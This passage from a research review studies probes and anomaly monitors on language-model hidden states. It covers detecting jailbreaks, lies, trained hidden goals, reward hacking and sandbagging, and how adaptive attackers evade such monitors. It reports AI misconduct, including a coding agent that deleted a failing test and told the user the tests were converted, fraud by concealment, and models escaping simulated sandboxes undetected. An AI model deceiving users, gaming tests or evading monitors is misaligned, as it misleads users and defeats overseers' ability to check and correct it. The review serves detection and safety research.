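4. Flag the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold chosen for a 10% FPR.

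Across four models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the monitor flagged 92% to 100% of DAN prompts, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. It flagged 65.5% to 99% of GCG attacks, which append a string of tokens optimized by computer. The false positive rate in the jailbreak tests was 13% to 22%, well above the target.

Jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies in the first six layers, while prompt injections stood out in the middle layers and backdoors mostly in later ones. Min and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks contain unusual token patterns that disrupt early processing. A control experiment supports this for Llama 3. When they removed the jailbreak text and left only the harmful request, the monitor flagged 27% of prompts, not far above its rate for harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, however, it flagged 92% of the bare requests, so that model's states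 also reflected what the request was about.

Doda's probes have the opposite weakness. Because they were trained on plainly worded requests, they detect fewer requests when a jailbreak template is added. The detection rate fell from 95.0% to 63.6% in OLMo 3 7B, and from 94.6% to 86.9% in Mistral 7B. The probes read the last prompt token, at a layer the paper doesn't name.

Doda also measured how much of the relevant information the probes could use. Each probe first reduces the state to 64 numbers, so it can respond to movement in at most 64 directions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, such a probe captures on average 1.6% of the squared length of a random direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it captured 9.0% of the direction that separated plain harmful prompts from harmless prompts, but only 3.5% of the direction that separated missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts. Widening the probe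 to 1,024 numbers raised jailbreak detection only from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, and lowered it to 55.7% in OLMo 3. More capacity doesn't help much if the training data don't teach the probe to use the right directions.

Following the state through the user's whole message worked much better. Doda fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as switching between a few typical conditions. One was trained on the token-by-token states from plain harmful prompts and the other on those from harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks in either training set. The score is how much better the first model fits a new message than the second does, averaged over tokens.

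| Model | Jailbreaks flagged, last token | Jailbreaks flagged, sequence | XSTest false positives, last token | XSTest false positives, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

Length may account for part of the improvement. Doda found that most correlations between length and score within each test set were about 0.3 or lower. But jailbreak templates make prompts long, while XSTest questions are short, so a score that rises with length would still separate the two sets. Long harmless prompts, such as a pasted contract followed by a question, would be a better test.

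### Why the best layer varies

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. Gemma models show the largest drop at the last layer in both the entropy trend and the trained probes, although the two papers used different generations of Gemma. The way these models produce output may make jailbreaks harder to detect from the last state. Hugging Face also normalizes only the last state in the list of hidden states it returns, which could contribute to the drop.

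The model's training also matters. Nikolenko and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, which have no safety training for a jailbreak to bypass. Their scores therefore detect harmful requests but don't measure whether an attack succeeds. In guard models, training pushes the verdict toward the last layer, but *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes leading guard models for relying only on that layer and argues that they should use the internal layers as well.

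In a chat model, refusals may matter more than any of these factors. The final-layer state at the end of the prompt determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer, which largely determine whether the answer begins with a refusal. On a test of plainly worded harmful requests, which the model usually refuses, a last-layer probe can therefore succeed by detecting the coming refusal. A successful jailbreak removes this signal because the model starts complying instead, but earlier layers might still represent the request as harmful.

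*Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that probes on intermediate layers detected harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy, and that the relevant features persisted even when the model complied. The guardrail of Saglam and colleagues shows that the last layer can also retain a usable signal in such cases, perhaps in the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

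If this explanation is right, probes at the last layer should do about as well as probes at earlier layers on requests that the model refuses, and worse on jailbreaks that succeed. Sim and Park can't test this prediction with their results, because they label prompts as safe or unsafe and probe the model before it answers. Testing it would require recording each answer, separating the harmful prompts that the model refused from those that succeeded, and comparing the layers on each group.

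## Detecting deception from internal states

Deception is harder to label than jailbreak success, which can be judged from the model's answers alone. A false statement is deceptive only if the model represents it as false, and a transcript often doesn't show whether it does. If the labels are wrong, the test results mean little, because a detector that misses half the "lies" may be correct if those statements were honest mistakes.

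A model's written reasoning sometimes makes it clear that the model deceived the user, but many transcripts contain no such admission. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a coding agent had to update a set of software tests. The agent deleted a failing test, noted in its reasoning that it had done so, and then told the user that the tests had been converted.

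### Four kinds of falsehood

Researchers often say that a model "believes" what it represents as true. With that shorthand, a false statement can come about in at least four ways:

| Kind | Example | What the model believes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A model gives the wrong year for a battle because it learned the wrong year | The false statement |
| Role play | A model speaking as Aristotle denies that the Earth orbits the Sun | Unclear |
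| Prompted lie | A system prompt tells a model to answer trivia questions wrongly | Probably the true answer |
| Trained hidden belief | A model trained to treat every user as a woman denies knowing the user's gender | That the user is a woman |

The Aristotle example comes from *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which examines whether a role changes only the model's output or also what the model represents as true.

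Some deceptive behavior may involve no belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such behavior to a stick insect's appearance, which fools predators without any strategy on the insect's part. They argue that many published examples of model deception could likewise be reflexes or responses to cues. To show that a behavior is strategic, a researcher has to work out what the model would have done in other situations.

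### Evidence of what a model believes

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, a paper from the research organization FAR.AI, accept three kinds of evidence:

- **Context:** the conversation itself contains the truth, as when a tool returns an error and the assistant reports success.
- **Neutral questioning:** the model gives one answer when nothing is at stake and another under pressure.
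- **Training:** the model could have done well in training only by learning the fact in question.

They call a falsehood contextual if a reader can identify it from the transcript, and introspective otherwise. Labeling an introspective falsehood requires knowledge of the particular model, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

Neutral questioning is a common way to establish what a model believes. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes asking each question neutrally, asking it again under pressure such as a threat or a role-play framing, and having a second model check contradictions between the answers. However, the pressure may change the model's belief as well as its answer. For example, a model told to play a flat-earther may represent the Earth as flat while it plays the role.

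Cooney and colleagues also point out that testing lie detectors is circular, because proving that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can expose.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compared the same detectors on prompted and trained lies. For prompted lies, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then had it answer them again under a system prompt that encouraged either honesty or lying. They used 64 system prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The dataset has about 5,000 samples, and they ran it on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

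Lies that models had been trained to tell took more work to study. A survey of seven existing families of models trained to conceal something found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The researchers therefore trained 13 models of their own from two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each one reasons openly about its secret in its chain of thought (the text it writes before answering) and then denies the secret in its answer.

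To check that a belief was more than a memorized script, they tested some of the models on tasks unlike their training data. One was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The models with a secret about gender acted on it in 60% of such cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new mathematics questions, the models that secretly underperform at the subject reasoned about doing so.

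The paper compares four detectors:

- A **chain-of-thought judge**, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the reasoning and the answer and rates how likely it is that the model lied.
- The **Apollo probe** follows Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. It learns from true and false facts completed under honest or deceptive instructions, and averages its score over the tokens of an answer.
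- The **Did-You-Lie probe** reads the token at which the model answers yes or no to a follow-up question such as "did you lie in the last message?"
- The **unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and uses the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each.

Both probes use a single layer of the residual stream, which Cooney and colleagues selected by grid search, so the probe results do not test the last layer. The unrelated-questions classifier uses only output probabilities.

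On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. On trained lies, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
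|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. This score overstates its ability, because Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief.

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance while its AUROC was still 0.75, mostly because Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary instruction-following answers would exceed it. If the scores of lies and honest answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to about 9% recall at a 1% FPR, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.54. The probe still ranks lies somewhat above honest answers, but that ranking is almost useless to an operator who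 needs few false alarms.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Recall fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the released code for calibrating the threshold.

Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the secret about gender through a system prompt instead of training, which helps show whether the drop came from the kind of lie or from fine-tuning. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were still near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning weakened its signal in the trained models.

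Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several. But they don't think current detectors can establish with at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has some goal. A formal safety argument might need that kind of claim.

### Training on many kinds of lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better results. Their training set, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood, usually a contextual one. In about three quarters of the transcripts, the assistant answers honestly or falsely and then responds, again honestly or falsely, to a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" All four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed just by treating "yes" as a sign of deception.

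They trained four kinds of probe, ranging from averaged linear classifiers to a small transformer they call the axial probe. All four read the same six layers, from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, so none reads the last layer. In a 60-layer model, the deepest layer they read would be layer 54.

At test time, they often append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The score is

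contrast = score with "Yes" − score with "No"

The contrast should be positive if the earlier answer was a lie, because "Yes" is then false and "No" is true, and negative if the answer was honest. If a sinister subject raises both scores equally, its effect cancels out.

The main test used agents in SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two simulated environments in which an agent performs an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a hidden harmful one. The baselines included text monitors, language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. The best probes had an AUROC of 98.7% in SHADE-Arena and 98.0% in BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest text monitors.

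The difference is larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate on Qwen3.5-397B, a probe based on how activations vary together across tokens caught more of the steps from the first harmful action onward than a text monitor using Kimi K3, another large open-weight model. The gap was 25 to 28 percentage points. On each of the three largest models, the best probe caught more of these steps than the text monitor or the model's own yes-or-no report.

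Results would probably be weaker in deployment. The 1% FPR holds by construction because the thresholds were set on the same harmless steps used to measure it. The rate is also per step, so false alarms can add up over a long run, as they can over tokens in TrajGuard. In BashArena, long runs caused false positives until the follow-up question was changed to the more specific "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" An operator can ask that only after guessing what kind of misbehavior to expect.

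The probes also had access to more information than the text monitors. The researchers had instructed the agent to pursue the hidden task, and the agent's activations could reflect that instruction, which the text monitors apparently couldn't read. A model that developed a harmful plan without instructions would have no such text in its context. Counting the steps before the first harmful action as harmless reduces this problem, because the instruction was already present in those steps and a probe that detected only the instruction would produce false positives.

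FIBS is largely artificial, and few of its rows contain reasoning. FAR.AI has since published *SynthDeception* (2026), a set of more realistic agent scenarios from several fields, to test both FIBS probes and probes trained on the new data. It covers a wider range of situations, but because it is fully synthetic, testing on it does not show how often a probe would raise false alarms on real traffic.

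### Hidden goals and absent beliefs

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that no one can identify from the transcript. They used seven of the trained models from Cooney and colleagues and added one of their own, all based on Qwen3.6-27B. Each model denied having its own hidden goal, which was a lie, and denied having other models' goals, which was honest. The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models, 81% and 83% for the two with secrets about gender, and 63% for the one that underperforms at mathematics.

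The new model steers corporate customers toward a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free-tier users. When the system prompt identified the user as a corporate customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt identified the user as being on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal, no more than chance.

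Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free tier the model adopts a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal, so the denial isn't a lie. They explain the failure on the mathematics model similarly, and they have some independent evidence, since the AUROC rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. The explanation is plausible but risky to rely on, because if every missed lie can be explained as a missing belief, no result can show that the probe has failed. A probe that works only while the goal is active also gives little reassurance to an operator who wants to know whether a model has a harmful goal.

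These results are far better than those of Cooney and colleagues on closely related models. Larger training data and more layers can't fully explain the difference, because a baseline that Hollinsworth and colleagues included, which needs no training, did about as well as the axial probe. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The baseline is the log-probability of the confessing reply minus that of the denying reply. Much of the improvement therefore probably comes from the test itself, which removed doubtful cases by keeping only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor flagged as lies and honest denials that it didn't.

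They also tested two kinds of lie that arise without a hidden goal:

- In one test, a hint pushed the model to change an answer that it had given ten times out of ten under neutral conditions. Both the axial probe and the untrained baseline were nearly perfect on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more.
- In the other, Chinese models answered politically sensitive questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 98% except on the smallest model. However, the test included only answers that a judge rated as extremely deceptive or fully truthful. Such answers also differ in content and tone, so this is weaker evidence that the probes detect what the model believes.

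### What truth and lie probes leave out

A model can deceive someone without making a false statement. *FraudBench* (Kolt, 2026) tested 20 language models in 159 scenarios based on US court cases, where they could misrepresent or conceal a fact. The models committed fraud by concealment more often than by misrepresentation. Their overall fraud rate was 21.4% when they acted directly for a user and were not pressured to cheat.

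FIBS probes target statements a model knows are false, so they have nothing to score when it only omits information. A follow-up question might help by eliciting a statement they can score. For example, if a model hides a regulator's investigation from a client and then says "No" when asked whether it left out anything important, the denial is false. FraudBench didn't test whether such questions help.

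Other probes target a specific kind of misbehavior, such as reward hacking, instead of lying. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by cheating, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that three large open-weight models did this in 50% to 96% of runs on three agent benchmarks. It found a direction associated with reward hacking by taking the difference in means between simple synthetic code examples. It reports that probes for this signal generalize well beyond their training data and catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

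Cheating was so common in these benchmarks that even a mediocre probe's flags would usually be correct. If a probe had 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate, 94% of its flags would be correct if half of all runs involved cheating, but only 14% would be if 1% of runs did.

The direction's meaning is also less certain than the title suggests. Goodfire interpreted it by looking for internet passages that activate it strongly. One describes computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that hid information in an image. A model isn't cheating when it reads about cheating, so the signal may respond partly to the topic of cheating, in which case a harmless conversation about exam fraud could set it off.

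Probes that detect one kind of deception well have often failed on another. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a competition in which each of the five linear probes tested did significantly worse than chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset, where it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones. A small language model that read the text did well on most forms of deception.

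*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) also reports false alarms on honest answers. Its probes improved when each was aimed at a specific kind of deception. More varied training data may not be enough on its own. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on the more varied data from that research group, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

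### A signal that accompanies an answer

Many lie detectors for language models rely on a truth direction, along which a model's internal states vary with whether a statement is true. Role play can test whether, as hoped, a lying model's states along this direction contradict what it says.

In a companion post on their role-play study, Sturgeon and colleagues compare falsehoods that people of some era believed with falsehoods on the same topics that they didn't believe. For instance, a scholar in 1500 would agree that the Sun orbits the Earth, but not that it orbits the Moon. If a probe's reading rises only for the first claim, the probe is tracking the persona's beliefs rather than the truth.

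Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. With this persona, the models labeled 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed in 1500 as true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' outputs shifted with the answers, so a lie detector based on them would tend to classify these false answers as sincere.

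Ghosh then removed the truth direction from the models' states, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. A probe at the answer position correlated at 0.82 to 0.94 with the model's answer, but the probe's direction also accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect.

A simple example shows how a signal can predict an answer without producing it. Suppose a persona changes two coordinates of a state, t and a, from −1 to +1, and the model chooses between "true" and "false" by the logit gap

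gap = 0.1t + 2a

Adding the persona moves the gap from −2.1 to +2.1 and changes the model's answer from "false" to "true". A probe that reads t predicts every answer correctly. But if a researcher sets t to zero, the persona still moves the gap from −2 to +2, and no answer changes. Setting t to zero removes only about 5% of the persona's effect on the gap, because a produces the rest.

Ghosh expresses more confidence in the effect than in the mechanism, and the experiments cover only linear probes. A model may also store the same information in several directions, so removing one leaves the others intact. The small effect shows that this direction isn't necessary, but truth could still influence the answer in another way.

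A monitor only needs correlation, so a probe that reads *t* can be useful as long as *t* and *a* change together. But nothing in the computation forces them to. In another persona, or after further training, *a* could change while *t* stays the same, and the probe would be wrong without any visible sign. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models encode the same trait differently under different personas, so a probe built on the default assistant may degrade when the model leaves that role.

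### How much of this reaches the last layer

The FIBS results come from earlier layers, and the single-layer probes in the AI Security Institute's study don't single out the final layer. The choice of layer mattered little in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, so the final layer might work nearly as well, but this extrapolates from one model.

Two of the detectors are directly relevant to the final-layer state, although their designers didn't present them that way. The untrained baseline in *Telling FIBS* compares the log-probabilities of two replies. If each reply is a single token, the difference equals (w_No − w_Yes)·u, where u is the normalized final-layer state just before the reply and w_No and w_Yes are the tokens' unembedding rows. This is a linear probe on the last layer whose weights come from the model itself. The baseline matched the trained probes at detecting hidden goals and,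 in the larger models, answers changed by a hint. In the agent tests, it caught fewer harmful steps than the best probe at a 1% false-positive rate. So in some settings the final-layer state contains a usable sign of a lie even when the model denies its goal, because the model favors the denial by a smaller margin when it is false.

The unrelated-questions classifier, which uses one such difference after each of its 50 questions, is less encouraging because its accuracy fell to chance on trained lies. It isn't clear that relying on the last layer caused this, because a version that Cooney and colleagues tried with residual-stream activations instead of log-probabilities had a lower median balanced accuracy on prompted lies (0.76 compared with 0.81).

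Both detectors read the state after a follow-up question, which probably matters a great deal. A question about honesty makes the model's knowledge of its own lie relevant to the next token, so the final layer is more likely to represent it. That knowledge may not be relevant while the model is telling the lie. Suppose one model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it was prompted to lie, and another says so by mistake. In both cases, the final-layer state just before the answer has to make "Sydney" likely. Any difference between the two states has to show up in the probabilities of other tokens, and it may be small. Perhaps "Canberra" ranks higher for the model that is lying. This is an inference from the information limit on a single final-layer state, and none of these experiments tests it.

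The last layer does make Ghosh's distinction easy to check. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, then removing it from u changes the logit gap between tokens i and k by

−(v·u) (w_i − w_k)·v

Anyone with the unembedding matrix can compute, without running an experiment, whether the probe direction v influences the model's choice between tokens i and k. If v is perpendicular to w_i − w_k, it has no influence on that choice, however well the probe predicts which token the model will pick.

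The case for unsupervised statistics, such as the length of a final-layer state or its Mahalanobis distance, is much weaker. Every successful detector described here used labeled examples, a question about honesty, or both. A distance monitor uses neither, so it can detect a lie only if lying makes the whole state unusual. The distance monitor in MOOD missed nearly all lies about missing tools, but it used a guard model's states, so the lying model's final layer might carry a stronger signal.

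## How well detection holds up against adaptive attacks

Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed tests, in which researchers collect attack prompts or lies and then count how many a monitor flags. These tests estimate average recall over a sample of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker (a user or the model itself) changes the attack to lower the monitor's score, so the test estimates recall against the best attack that someone can find with a given amount of knowledge and effort.

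*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) studies models that deliberately underperform on tests. A simple audit of the models' text reached an AUROC of 0.978 against the original attack. This fell to 0.560 after the attacker changed some wording, and the reworded attack still worked. The paper recommends treating a detector's score as evidence only about the attack it was tested against.

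### Why reading the source of the output is not enough

It is tempting to think that a monitor of the final-layer state must be hard to evade, because that state produces the output. The argument has three steps:

1. The final-layer state determines the probabilities of the next token.
2. Harmful output must therefore leave a trace in the final-layer states.
3. A monitor that reads those states must therefore catch harmful output.

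Step 1 is true, and step 2 is true in a weak sense. If one prompt makes a harmful answer likely and another makes it unlikely, their next-token distributions must differ somewhere along that answer, so their final-layer states must differ too. But the difference can be small at each token, and it can take a different form in each attack.

Step 3 doesn't follow, because a monitor reduces the state to a score, and very different states can have the same score. For example, in the toy model with the tokens "cup", "glass", "bowl" and "sink", the normalized states (a, b) satisfy a² + b² = 2. A probe that reads the first coordinate gives (0.2, 1.4) and (0.2, −1.4) the same score, 0.2, but the model assigns 92% probability to "glass" in the first state and 94% to "bowl" in the second. If "bowl" were the start of a harmful answer, this probe couldn't detect it.

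A Mahalanobis distance uses every coordinate, but it also reduces them to a single number. Every state inside the ellipsoid set by the threshold passes, and steps 1 and 2 don't imply that harmful output requires a state outside it. A normal score therefore doesn't establish that the output is harmless.

One possible fix is to score something that directly controls the output. A monitor could read the gap between the logits of "Sure" and "Sorry" at the start of an answer, which an attacker can't change without also changing the model's choice between those words. But harmless answers also start with "Sure", so the gap wouldn't reliably identify harmful ones. Another fix is to recover the whole preceding text from the state, which Nikolaou and colleagues showed is possible in principle. The monitor would then have the same information as a text monitor, and would still have to judge whether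 the text is harmful.

The toy model doesn't prove that attacks on real monitors will succeed, because a real attacker chooses words and can't set the coordinates directly. Those words must produce a harmful answer while keeping the score low at every position the monitor reads. Experiments are needed to show whether such words exist and how hard they are to find. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that probes and Gaussian anomaly detectors lost much of their recall against informed attackers, though evasion made the model worse at one complex task, writing database queries.

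However, *Activation Monitoring*, a workshop paper from the same year, found that monitors of internal activations withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access. The two findings are compatible, since a monitor can lose much of its recall and still do better than a text classifier.

The workshop paper also found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is a reason to use both. If each misses 20% of attacks independently, a system that flags anything either one flags misses only 4%. The false positive rate rises to about 2% if each has an independent rate of 1%. But an attacker who knows about both monitors can try to evade them together, so errors that are independent in a fixed test may become correlated.

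### What a robustness claim should report

A claim that a monitor is robust means little without a description of the attacker. Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield*, for example, assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and the detector's reference statistics and threshold, but can't alter any of them. The attacker can only add text to the end of a prompt, using at most 600 optimization steps. A user of a hosted chatbot knows far less, perhaps only whether the service blocked a message. A monitor that fails against the fully informed attacker might still be useful against that user.

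The claim should also include recall at a fixed false positive rate. Bailey and colleagues use 1%, because a chatbot should rarely refuse harmless requests. They also resample the data to estimate the uncertainty, since recall sometimes changes sharply between false positive rates of 1% and 2%.

Recall can drop seriously while AUROC barely changes, even without an adaptive attack. *Latent Undertow* (2026) added ordinary typing errors to the test prompts of a linear probe that reads one token position. The AUROC fell by only 0.55 percentage points, but more malicious prompts scored below the fixed threshold. If the scores for malicious and benign prompts are normally distributed with equal variance, a fall in AUROC from 0.998 to 0.9925 raises the share of malicious prompts the probe misses at a 1% FPR from about 4% to about 13%.

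When *Latent Undertow* held out whole datasets from training, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five model architectures, even without typing errors. Under the same assumption about the scores, recall at a 1% FPR would be only 14% to 37%, so an attacker using unfamiliar prompts could usually evade the probe without knowing how it works.

Results can also differ greatly between models. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested four kinds of adaptive attack on probes that read the model while it answers. On a Llama model, a probe at layer 1 caught every attack of two kinds and 65% of a third kind, which the researchers had selected for low probe scores. On a Mistral model, the corresponding probe caught none of the adaptive attacks.

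The Llama probe also stopped every attack of the fourth kind, but it flagged all the comparable harmless conversations too, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. Evaluators can discover this failure only if the harmless cases have the same unusual features as the attacks. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* reports a similar problem with a probe trained to tell sandbagging models from their base model. The probe flagged 99% of examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging.

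Finally, a claim about robustness should cover whether the harmful output was still useful to the attacker. Suppose a monitor flags 40 of 100 attacks, and only 10 of the other 60 produce a usable harmful answer. Its recall is 40%, but the attacker succeeds only 10% of the time, so reporting recall alone would make the monitor look weaker than it is in practice. Bailey and colleagues therefore measure evasion and the model's behavior together. For database queries, they run the code the model writes and check whether it returns the right entries.

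The opposite error is to count attacks that were inactive during testing. In the sandbagging study, eight models were meant to underperform when they saw a trigger. They underperformed under the prompt used to validate them, but not under the prompt used to test the detectors, so the detectors' scores on those models don't measure how well they catch an active attack. An evaluator has to check that the attack works in every condition where a detector is scored.

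### A detector that reads several layers and positions

Derya and Sunar's rebuilt version of JBShield, an earlier jailbreak detector, is one of the few distance monitors tested against a fully informed attacker. It uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct's hidden states at layers 18, 25 and 32 (the final layer) for the last five tokens of the prompt. It computes the cosine similarity between each of these 15 states and the refusal direction for that layer, defined as the difference between the mean states of harmful and harmless prompts.

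The detector then treats the 15 cosines as a new vector. Using shrinkage, it fits a mean and covariance to each of two groups, 100 harmless prompts and 100 plainly worded harmful ones. It scores a new prompt by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearer group. The covariance is much easier to estimate with 15 numbers per prompt than with full states. The detector counts a plainly harmful request as normal, so the model itself has to refuse it.

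At a 5% false positive rate, the rebuilt detector caught all 164 attack prompts that Derya and Sunar had optimized against the original JBShield. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 81.1%. Because the prompts were optimized against a different detector, these results don't show how well the rebuilt one withstands an attack adapted to it. The test also included only 200 ordinary prompts, harmless and harmful together, so the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends on very few of them.

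Across nine standard jailbreak methods, with 50 prompts each, recall at a 5% false positive rate averaged about 90% but ranged from 58% to 100%. An attacker could choose the method with 58% recall, which produces natural-sounding prompts whose states lie close to those of harmless prompts.

When the attacker knew everything about the rebuilt detector, 7% of attacks both evaded it and produced a harmful answer. This is a much stronger result than a high score on a fixed test, but there are several reasons for caution:

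- With about 100 prompts per attack, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 14%.
- The 7% figure applies at the threshold for a 5% FPR, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms on a service with a million conversations. A stricter limit on false alarms would probably let more attacks through.
- An attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 52% of the time. The real figure may be lower for repeated attempts at one request, because Derya and Sunar found that the successes were concentrated among requests that were easy to disguise.
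- The experiments cover one model and one family of attacks.

It is also unclear how much the final layer contributed. The result supports combining several layers and positions, but it includes no figure for an informed attack on the final layer alone.

### Whether internal monitoring can replace visible reasoning

Robust internal monitors would be especially valuable now because developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, and that source of evidence is weakening. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make this oversight possible are declining. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are declining faster than they had expected.

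Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the AISI findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

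AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

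These trends will probably continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study, found that better prediction during pretraining improves reasoning without written steps. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more capable.

AISI believes other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The results on trained lies are consistent with this view, although the selection of those lies favored the chain-of-thought judge. Cooney and colleagues excluded adversarial pressure on the detectors from their study, and they describe training models directly against detectors as an important next step.

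Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still happens in its hidden states, so a monitor that reads those states could in principle detect it when a text monitor can't. But the final layer may be a poor place to look, because it can omit steps that don't affect the next token.

The table shows whether the main results of several studies include tests against an informed attacker. The distance monitor of Feng and colleagues and the unrelated-questions classifier of Cooney and colleagues both use only a model's last layer, and neither was tested against such an attacker.

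| Study | What the detectors read | Main test | Informed attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Guard model's final layer | Seven fixed sets of new failures | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Attention and MLP steps throughout the model | Four fixed sources of attacks | No |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Intermediate layers, or a retrained last block | Attacks written against other models | No |
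| Cooney and colleagues | One selected layer, output probabilities or written reasoning | Prompted and trained lies | No |
| *Activation Monitoring* | Internal activations | Attackers with different levels of access | Yes |
| Bailey and colleagues | Mostly several layers combined | Attacks aimed at the monitors | Yes |
| *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* | Selected layers during the answer | Four kinds of adaptive attack | Yes |
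| Derya and Sunar | Layers 18, 25 and 32 at five positions | Attacker with full knowledge of the detector | Yes |
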